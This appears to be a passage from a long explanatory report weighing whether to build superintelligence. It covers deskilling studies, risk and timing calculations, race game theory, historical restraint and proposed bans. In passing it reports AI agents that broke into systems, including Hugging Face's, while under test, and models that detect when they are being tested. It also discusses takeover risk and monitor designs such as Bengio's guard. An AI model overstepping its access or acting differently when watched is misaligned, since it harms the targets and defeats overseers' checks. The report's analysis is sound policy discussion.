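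| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, by random assignment | Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz and the others 67%. AI saved no significant amount of time |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | 3,562 people in four online experiments did a task with or without AI, then a different task alone | AI improved the first task but not the second. On moving to solo work, its users' intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% on average |
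| Budzyń and colleagues (2025) | 19 experienced doctors in Poland, before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies | In examinations without AI, the share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |

The first two studies are about people who were still learning, and they suggest that how people use the machine matters a great deal. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment at Anthropic, engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did about as well as those without it, while those who let it write the code did much worse. But these groups were small and the engineers had in effect sorted themselves into them, so keener people may simply have asked more questions. The Turkish result with hints is better evidence because the researchers decided who got which version.

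The Polish study is the most worrying, because the doctors already had the skill and a missed growth can become cancer. It also has the weakest design, since nobody assigned the doctors at random and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The fall in motivation that Wu and colleagues found may be brief, because they measured it within a single session. None of the four studies followed people for years, so they can't show whether a lost skill comes back with practice.

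### What ordinary tools already take

None of these losses of skill required a machine that thinks. A tool only has to be reliable enough that people stop practising. The program in the Polish clinics can only mark suspicious patches on a video image. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful, and *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* cites a 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow and others on how people use search engines as an external memory.

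Ordinary tools can also stop people from being the best at something or from being needed. Runners lost to horses long before Lee lost to AlphaGo, and power looms, which had no intelligence, made handloom weavers unnecessary. Even the achievement gap can open without much machine intelligence, as when a driver relies on satellite navigation to cross an unfamiliar city.

Thinking machines would differ from earlier machines in their breadth. Until the 1960s NASA employed people, many of them women, to do calculations by hand. When electronic computers arrived, one of these employees, Dorothy Vaughan, taught herself Fortran and then taught it to her colleagues. They could move into programming because the new machines needed programmers. Machines that could do any intellectual work would also be able to do the programming, and whatever people turned to after that. Only machines of that kind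 could bring about Bostrom's deep redundancy, or leave a mathematician with no open problem she could hope to be the first to solve.

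## Which fears give reasons not to build

A good reason not to build a machine can still lose to better reasons for building it. The simple argument against thinking machines, that people ought not to do things that will have dreadful consequences, ignores this and treats the consequences as certain. A more careful version has five premises:

1. There is a real enough danger that the machines will do harm.
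2. The harm would be very great, or nobody could undo it.
3. People can get the benefits in a safer way, or later.
4. People are able to refrain from building the machines.
5. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it.
6. Therefore people ought not to build the machines, at least for now.

The first two premises have to be judged together, because a 1 per cent chance of a minor harm hardly matters, while the same chance that a machine will kill everyone matters a great deal. The third affects how long people should hold off. If the benefits will be available later but there is no safer way to get them, the argument supports a delay, not a permanent ban. The fourth depends mostly on whether governments could enforce a ban, which is a question about politics rather than the fears. The fifth is unnecessary for someone who simply adds up harms and benefits, but it might make building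 wrong even when the odds are good.

### What each fear would forbid

The three fears support different premises and would justify forbidding different things. Domination has two rows in the table because either the machines or the people who own them might dominate.

| Fear | Real enough danger? | Great or irreversible harm? | Benefits available another way? | Consent needed? | What it would forbid |
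|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing our superiority | Yes, almost certain if machines think | No, mostly hurt pride that fades | No, since any thinking machine ends the monopoly | No, nobody has a right to be the only reasoner | All thinking machines, if it were strong enough to forbid any |
| Being supplanted | Yes at work, less clear in politics | Yes, if people lose income and influence for good | Largely, by sharing the income and keeping people in key roles | Not for ordinary competition, but yes for replacing humanity | Certain uses, such as running a state without its citizens' help |
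| Being dominated by machines | Uncertain, but too likely to ignore | Yes, a takeover is permanent by definition | Partly, with tools and weaker systems | Yes | Autonomous superintelligence |
| Being dominated by the machines' owners | Yes, and it needs no superintelligence | Yes, if nobody can remove them | Yes, almost entirely | Yes | Certain uses, such as obedient armies and police |

The fear of losing our superiority has the least support of these fears, yet it would rule out the most machines, including one that proved theorems in isolation and harmed no one. The evidence about dehumanisation is more serious, but it counts only against giving machines a sympathetic manner.

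People who lose their work to machines have a strong claim to help, but societies have not usually let workers veto cheaper methods. Handloom weavers, for example, could not veto the power loom. A state that had stopped needing its citizens would be much harder to undo. The fear of being supplanted therefore counts mainly against particular uses of machines. It would count against AGI itself only if no country could keep to limits on those uses, for instance because countries that automated everything outcompeted the rest.

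Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, holds about the strongest version of the third fear. In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he called for an international ban on superintelligence, but not on AI in general. He argues that nuclear weapons are tools and that people decide whether to use them, whereas superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives.

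The fear of being ruled by the people who control the machines can also be a reason to build them. Amadori and colleagues report that some people who expect the winner of the race to disarm everyone else conclude that democracies must win it. This follows only if the winner can control its machine, so someone who doubts that anyone could has no reason to want their own side to build it first. Amadori and colleagues add that even a winning state might not remain stable at home.

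### Now, later or never

As a numerical example of this weighing, suppose humanity can build a superintelligence now, in ten years, or never. The best choice depends heavily on whose lives count, so the example uses two scales.

The first scale counts only people alive now and measures how many more years they can expect to live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the present average at 40 more years. He assumes that with a well-behaved superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that a machine built now kills everyone at once, and *q* the chance that one built in ten years does. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 8 per cent of those now alive would die during a ten-year wait, and the average person would live through 9.6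 years of it.

- Never: 40
- Now: 1,400 × (1 − *p*)
- In ten years: 9.6 + 0.92 × 1,400 × (1 − *q*)

The second scale also counts everyone who might live later. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes several positions, including that extinction is bad only because of how people die out, and that the loss of everything that would have come afterwards is a further evil. This scale assigns 100 to a long future with a well-behaved superintelligence, 50 to a long future without one, and 0 to extinction. Waiting ten years also carries a 1 per cent chance that something else ends humanity first, which is roughly what the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) suggest for a decade.

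- Never: 50
- Now: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- In ten years: 100 × 0.99 × (1 − *q*)

| Risk now (*p*) | Risk in ten years (*q*) | Living people: now | In ten years | Never | Whole future: now | In ten years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | **1,344** | 1,285 | 40 | 96 | **98** | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | **1,260** | 1,169 | 40 | **90** | 89 | 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,120 | **1,233** | 40 | 80 | **94** | 50 |
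| 90% | 70% | 140 | **396** | 40 | 10 | 30 | **50** |

If only living people count and the risk now is 10 per cent, a ten-year wait must reduce the risk by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk now is 50 per cent, about four points is enough, because people lose less by delaying a launch that may well kill them. If the whole future counts, just over one point is enough. If nobody uses the time to make the machine safer, waiting is pointless at any risk below about 90 per cent, whether we count only living people or the whole future.

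On the first scale, never building is better than building now only if the risk stays above about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. The threshold is this high because the lives gained are so long. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, never building would be better at any risk above 33 per cent. People may also value 1,400 years less than 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should refuse to build at any risk above 50 per cent.

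The important number on the second scale is the 50 assigned to never building superintelligence. If people could live nearly as well without it for millions of years, so that never building it was worth 95, they should refuse any risk above about 5 per cent. The median AI researcher gave 5 per cent as the answer to one of the survey questions about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who accept such an estimate may therefore disagree mainly about how good a future humans could have on their own.

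### The cost of delay

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", just more slowly. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. This is a serious answer to anyone who treats not building as the safe option, because if superintelligence would cure most diseases, a great many people die during each day of delay whom it could have saved.

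Bostrom also works out how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Counting only living people, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. Under the formula, it is best to wait as long as another year of research prevents more expected deaths than another year of ordinary life causes. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

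If the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch, because waiting barely reduces the risk when research is slow, and a short wait removes most of it when research is fast.

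These delays are too short, because the model gives everyone, including children, the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people die when they are old, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than in the model. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, which is closer to the real one, the best delay in the first case rises from eight months to almost eleven years.

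Bostrom's more elaborate models include a pause near the end. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual machine to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use. This is sensible if the developers can contain the machine during the pause, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also being tested when they did it.

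He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to secret military projects. Chips might keep improving, so progress would be sudden when the pause ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and to be modest about what it would achieve. They are weaker reasons to go ahead with building, because a list of ways building could backfire would include everyone's death.

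Bostrom gave the best-known argument for patience. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he pointed out that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support so many people that delaying expansion by even a second would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose them all. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

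The 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the later paper and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer isn't enough, since a policymaker may remember the conclusion and forget the restriction. The restriction matters a great deal. If someone had offered people in 1800 very long lives at a 90 per cent risk of extinction, the same calculation would have favoured accepting, and probably nobody now alive would have been born.

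The harm from waiting also depends on medical progress. Bostrom notes that if treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. Narrower AI systems might help to develop such treatments. Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a particularly strong reason to support medical research, including research that uses AI.

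### Precaution and irreversible steps

The calculations above need probabilities that nobody has. For such cases in environmental policy, governments adopted the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof that machines would take over before agreeing to any precautions, but it doesn't settle which precautions are worth taking.

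A stronger version of the precautionary principle would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe. It would forbid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it, since without the machine we might die in a pandemic it could have stopped. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed a narrower rule. People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad if they have no reliable probabilities, if some of the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and if they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.

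The first two conditions plausibly hold for superintelligence. Whether the third holds depends on the person. A healthy young person in a rich country might be content with an ordinary life, but a woman dying of cancer cares very much about a cure. Even for the young person, the rule assumes that one option actually guarantees a tolerable life.

Klotz appeals to precaution for a different reason. Given his doubts about how long intelligent species last, he argues that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for the conditions it needs to flourish. He concludes that we have a duty of caution, which is more urgent if the machines might be conscious, but he doesn't ask for an end to AI research. (The possible suffering of machines is a separate reason not to build them, whatever they might do to us.)

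Irreversibility gives even people who aren't timid a reason to wait. Suppose people are about to build a machine that is equally likely to be harmless or to have an 80 per cent chance of ending humanity. On the second scale, building it now is worth 60, the average of 100 and 20. Waiting ten years and building it anyway is worth 59, because there is a 1 per cent chance of some other disaster in the meantime. But if people can find out during those years which kind of machine it is, they can build it if it is harmless, which is worth 100, and leave it unbuilt if it is dangerous, which is worth 50. The average is 75, or 74 after allowing for the chance of another disaster.

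The extra 15 points come entirely from knowing more, since research has made the machine no safer. People gain those points only if their tests can tell the two kinds apart, which is harder when models can detect that they are being tested, and if they are willing to act on bad results after spending a great deal of money. Extinction is irreversible for everyone. Waiting is also irreversible for those who die in the meantime, but everyone else can still build later.

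### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, and any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1 per cent chance of killing him and two members of his family in the back seat.

Five minutes is a trivial gain, so the example doesn't show that a 1 per cent risk is always too high. The passenger might accept that risk if one of his family were having a heart attack, but he would still expect the driver to ask. The comparison with surgery fails because a surgeon explains the risks to one patient, who agrees to them, while a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risks on eight billion people, many of them healthy.

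People would not all want the same thing. Bostrom acknowledges that those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and comfortable people can wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off would favour moving sooner. That is a fair reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show that they would accept the risk, and many of them have grandchildren who would also be exposed to it.

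The sums also leave out whether people have consented to the risk, which most people care about. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally be read as the expected fraction of people who die. A launch certain to kill one person in five would then score the same as one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would let a company kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. It is hard to see why the company should be allowed to take the 20 per cent gamble without asking, especially since it might leave no survivors.

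Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that we risk other people's lives all the time without their consent, for instance by driving to work. He is right that imposing a risk of death isn't always wrong, but the size of the risk still matters, and so does whether people have any say in it. Traffic worldwide kills about one person in 7,000 each year, so a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be about 700 times as large. Most people who face the danger from cars also benefit from them, and they can vote for speed limits.

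Unanimous consent would be too much to ask, since a single refusal could then deny everyone a cure for cancer. Häggström accepts this and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That majority can't really consent for the people who vote against, or for future generations, who can't vote. But his standard is far better than leaving the decision to a few companies, and no developer has come close to meeting it. Unlike the other premises, the one about consent would no longer give a reason not to build if most people, properly informed, said yes.

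### Other dangers and old alarms

According to a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, the argument becomes more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI might design vaccines against new viruses, help to deflect an asteroid or slow climate change, so a ban might deprive us of the tools we need to survive.

AI could help with some of these dangers, but dealing with most of the examples doesn't require an autonomous superintelligence. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, and a program can design a vaccine without running the laboratory. This is therefore a good argument against banning all advanced AI, but Miotti doesn't propose that. Superintelligence would help most with dangers that need very fast or very clever responses, such as an engineered pandemic. But a more capable system might also help someone engineer a pandemic, and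 nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The same article calls the takeover story a persistent trope of science fiction. Inventions that turned out well have often alarmed people. When doctors were first developing in vitro fertilisation, some eminent scientists and ethicists warned of terrible results. The technique has since produced more than ten million children, who are about as healthy as other children. If fear were the only evidence against thinking machines, this history would be a good reason to ignore that fear.

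But some warnings about new technology have been right. In the 1920s public health experts warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Manufacturers went on selling it for decades, and it did poison people. The good warnings differed from the bad ones in their evidence, not in how frightened people were. Some evidence supports the case against superintelligence, including agents that knowingly broke into a company's systems. The historical record is also necessarily biased towards optimism about extinction, because people can look back only on the dangers they survived.

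The article adds that self-improvement can't go on indefinitely, since nearly every process levels off. That is probably true, but machines might level off far above human ability, and then the limit would not protect people from them.

### Tools and colleagues

The fear of being dominated by machines may count only against one way of building them. In an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should make intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. He thought the world already had enough conscious agents. One of his reasons was that artificial agents could not make credible promises. A person who breaks a contract can suffer for it, but punishment would do little to deter a machine with backup copies. He wanted laws to keep tools and colleagues distinct, for instance by penalising companies that made their products seem more human than they were.

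In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a design along these lines, which they call Scientist AI. One of its two main parts proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its makers would train it to describe the world accurately, not to please people or pursue goals in the world. A scientist could ask it which molecules are likely to block a virus and then decide what to do.

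Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI to guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. This seems more promising than asking one agent to supervise another, because the guard would have no goal in common with the agent. It would still have to recognize harmful actions designed to look harmless.

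The main objection is that tools are easy to turn into agents. A programmer needs only a loop that prompts the system for the action likely to make the most money, carries it out, reports the result and prompts the system again. Carlsmith's automated chief executive, built from separate programs, works in much the same way. Companies would also have a strong motive to write the loop. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools because they save people the time and effort of making each decision. Customers have since bought many agents, so he was right about the demand.

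This objection shows that a safe design would not remain safe on its own. The distinction is still useful, because somebody has to write the loop, connect it to bank accounts and laboratories, and leave it running, and laws can forbid those steps. However, people using a system far cleverer than themselves might give it control without noticing. If they always followed its recommendations because it was always right, they would be carrying out its plans without any loop. Dennett thought the greater danger was that people would hand authority to machines that were less competent than they seemed.

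Building tools instead of agents would do less to address the other fears. A Scientist AI that answered every question would end the human monopoly on reason as surely as an agent would. It could also take over much of the work of analysts and mathematicians, and a dictator could ask it how to find his opponents.

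## Whether development could be stopped, and who proposes it

The case against building thinking machines assumes that people can choose not to build them. Any one developer can refrain, but the usual objection is that somebody else would carry on, so stopping would only change who builds them first.

When the competitors are companies in the same country, a law can stop all of them at once, and governments can act quickly when they want to. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable two of them. The objection is more serious when the competitors are states, because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

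If the leader stops and a rival continues, the machine arrives later, by however long the rival needs to catch up. The rival may also depend on the leader's work. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system). If so, an American halt would leave China with less to steal, but this would only delay the machine.

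### The race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If only one builds, it scores 4, because it gets its way in everything, and the state that stops scores 1. Each scores 3 if both stop and 2 if both build. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

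A does better by building, whether B stops (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). B reasons in the same way, so both build and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These scores assume that whoever builds the machine controls it. If a superintelligence instead had a 50 per cent chance of destroying everyone, whoever built it, and destruction scored 0, the score for every outcome in which somebody builds one would halve.

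| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by stopping if B stops (3 against 2). If B builds, A should still build (1 against 0.5), since the danger exists anyway. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each leave to chase a hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each state would break a promise to stop unless somebody enforced it, here each will keep its promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is more than one in three.

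The game changes only when the risk of destruction reaches 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, building alone still scores 3.6, so the race goes on. These figures give destruction a score of 0, only one point worse than coming second, and most people would score it much lower. If destruction scores −16, the game changes at 5 per cent. Leaders who think losing the race is nearly as bad as destruction will therefore run risks that others would refuse.

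The two states may also disagree about the risk. If B thinks there is none, it will build, and A, knowing this, will build too, however great it thinks the risk is. So a government that wants to stop also has to convince its rival of the risk. The exception is when racing makes the machines more dangerous. If racing raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent, each state scores 0.4 when both build, and A would do better to stop alone and score 0.5.

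Penalties can keep states from building even in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that builds while the other stops gains one point, so a penalty of two points would deter it if it had a better than even chance of being caught.

### Earlier cases of restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. Complying was fairly easy because the pause was short, the field was small, the same public bodies paid for most of the research, and nobody expected to lose a war or a lot of money by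 waiting.

Restraint about human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then outlawed the cloning of people. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese researchers have cloned monkeys. But cloning is dangerous for the child and gives hardly anyone an advantage, since a country is no weaker for not having clones. Gene editing shows how easily one person can break such a norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, but a norm against building superintelligence might not survive a single violation.

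Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because states wanted them in order to beat other states. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

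The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after Nixon ended the American one. But the United States lost little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. A state that expected superintelligence to decide who ruled the world would have no such fallback if it stopped and its rivals continued.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who wrote the Persuasion article, prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But their development did not stop, and the number of states that have them has risen from one to nine. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 states might have them within about a decade, so treaties and inspections probably helped limit their spread.

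### What inspectors could check

The best reason to think a ban on superintelligence could work better than the Biological Weapons Convention is the size of the equipment. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make them, and that Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Governments could therefore count chips as they leave the factory and find most of the places that hold them in large numbers.

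It is harder to check what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model for customers, just as a vat for growing anthrax looks much like a vat for making vaccines. Inspectors would have to go in and examine the software, which companies and armies would hate. Even inspectors would miss some things. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive, and a better training method may exist only in its inventors' heads.

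Miotti admits that better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years. If the number of chips needed for a given model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 3,000 in five years. Western control of the supply chain will also matter less if China learns to make equally good chips. A ban would therefore be easiest to verify now, when fewer people are convinced it is needed.

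### Four proposals

By December 2026, the main proposals included a public statement, two bills, and a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow development.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Fears behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists and the public accept it | All three | A public appeal without legal force |
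| UK bill, introduced by Alex Sobel on 8 September 2026 | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the state | Domination by machines | Opposed by the government and unlikely to pass |
| US bill, announced by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar on 23 September 2026 | AI that at least matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | All three, but mainly being supplanted and dominated | In committee, and due to return in the new Congress |
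| Amodei's outline for legislation, 30 November 2026 | Models that fail safety tests, and self-improvement above a speed limit | Domination, by machines or by authoritarian states | An outline, not a bill |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The concerns it lists include economic obsolescence, loss of control, loss of dignity and extinction. Its signatories include former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

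The two conditions match two premises of the case against building, that the danger is real and that the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition holds. Scientists might find it hard to agree that a machine is safe when they can test only weaker ones, so the prohibition could last indefinitely, which many of its supporters would probably accept.

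### The British bill

ControlAI drafted the bill that Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced.

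This definition is very close to what philosophers mean by domination, because it depends on what a machine could do to us, whether or not it does it. It doesn't mention intelligence, so a program that could paralyse police computers might count as a superintelligence even if it were useless at everything else. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but had no way to threaten the state would be legal.

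It would be hard to show that a machine fits the definition before it is built, so the draft also covers what it calls "precursors". It would make automated AI research a crime if AI systems do a substantial part of the work and people don't approve the systems' aims and methods at each stage. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at hacking, manipulating people or acquiring money could also be a crime, and good intentions would be no defence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Companies that supply computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, what for.

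Those clauses would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's count. Whether that was legal in Britain would depend on how closely people approved what Claude does.

The draft bill applies only to work in the United Kingdom, but it would oblige the government to seek a worldwide treaty with inspections. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was set for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that bills of this kind rarely become law and that this one was unlikely to get much further without government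 support.

Burnham nevertheless shares much of the fear. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point at which it could improve itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his alternative, an international "Manchester Compact". Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks, and independent experts would check their work. He wants the G20 countries to sign it in November 2027.

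A committee of MPs has proposed a measure stronger than the compact but short of a ban. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit the use of a model. Such a regulator could prevent much of what Sobel wants to prevent if it were willing to use these powers, and nobody would have to define superintelligence.

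### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition would include AGI, which some philosophers and scientists think already exists. If they are right, the ban would apply to machines that millions of people already use.

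Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has broader worries than Sobel. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his October column in *The Atlantic*, reports his complaint that some of the richest men in Silicon Valley are ready to give up humanity's place to machines. He also said that for thousands of years only humans used language and solved hard mathematical problems, and that machines are now starting to replace us. He mostly fears that machines will supplant us, and partly that we will lose our superiority.

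The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate.

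Satellites would not be much help in enforcing that limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 290 days, using little more power than a thousand American homes. Such a project could fit in an ordinary warehouse, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chip sales.

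TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats won the November elections, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Wiblin's count. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a ban, it would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects those votes to be very hard to get at present levels of concern. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting company employees who report dangers, have a better chance.

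### Slowing down instead

People who work at AI companies have given some of the starkest warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* recounts Coxon's warning that even the people developing superintelligence think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at over 10 per cent. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

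Amodei has made more specific proposals. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), those in his second essay on "pacing the frontier" include requiring independent safety tests, letting the government block models that fail them, and giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

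The 90-day waiting period after each generation of models would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. In the fastest kind, each generation takes half as long to develop as the last. With the wait, there could never be more than about four generations a year, however fast the machines worked.

Miotti objects that slowing down does not reduce the danger of extinction, because it only postpones superintelligence. That is too strong, since researchers might use the extra time to make it safer, as Bostrom's calculations about delay assume. The objection is fair if nobody can make a superintelligence safe.

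Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The race argument also counts against his own plan for a 90-day wait. If China would use an American ban to get ahead, it would also use a 90-day wait, though it would gain much less. If an agreement could get China to wait 90 days too, it would already solve part of the problem of getting China to stop.

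### The opposition

President Trump rejects even milder limits. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) describes beating China in AI as one of Trump's top priorities, and quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His government gives its AI testing body about an eighth of the funding Britain gives its own. His vice president, JD Vance, has sounded less relaxed, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

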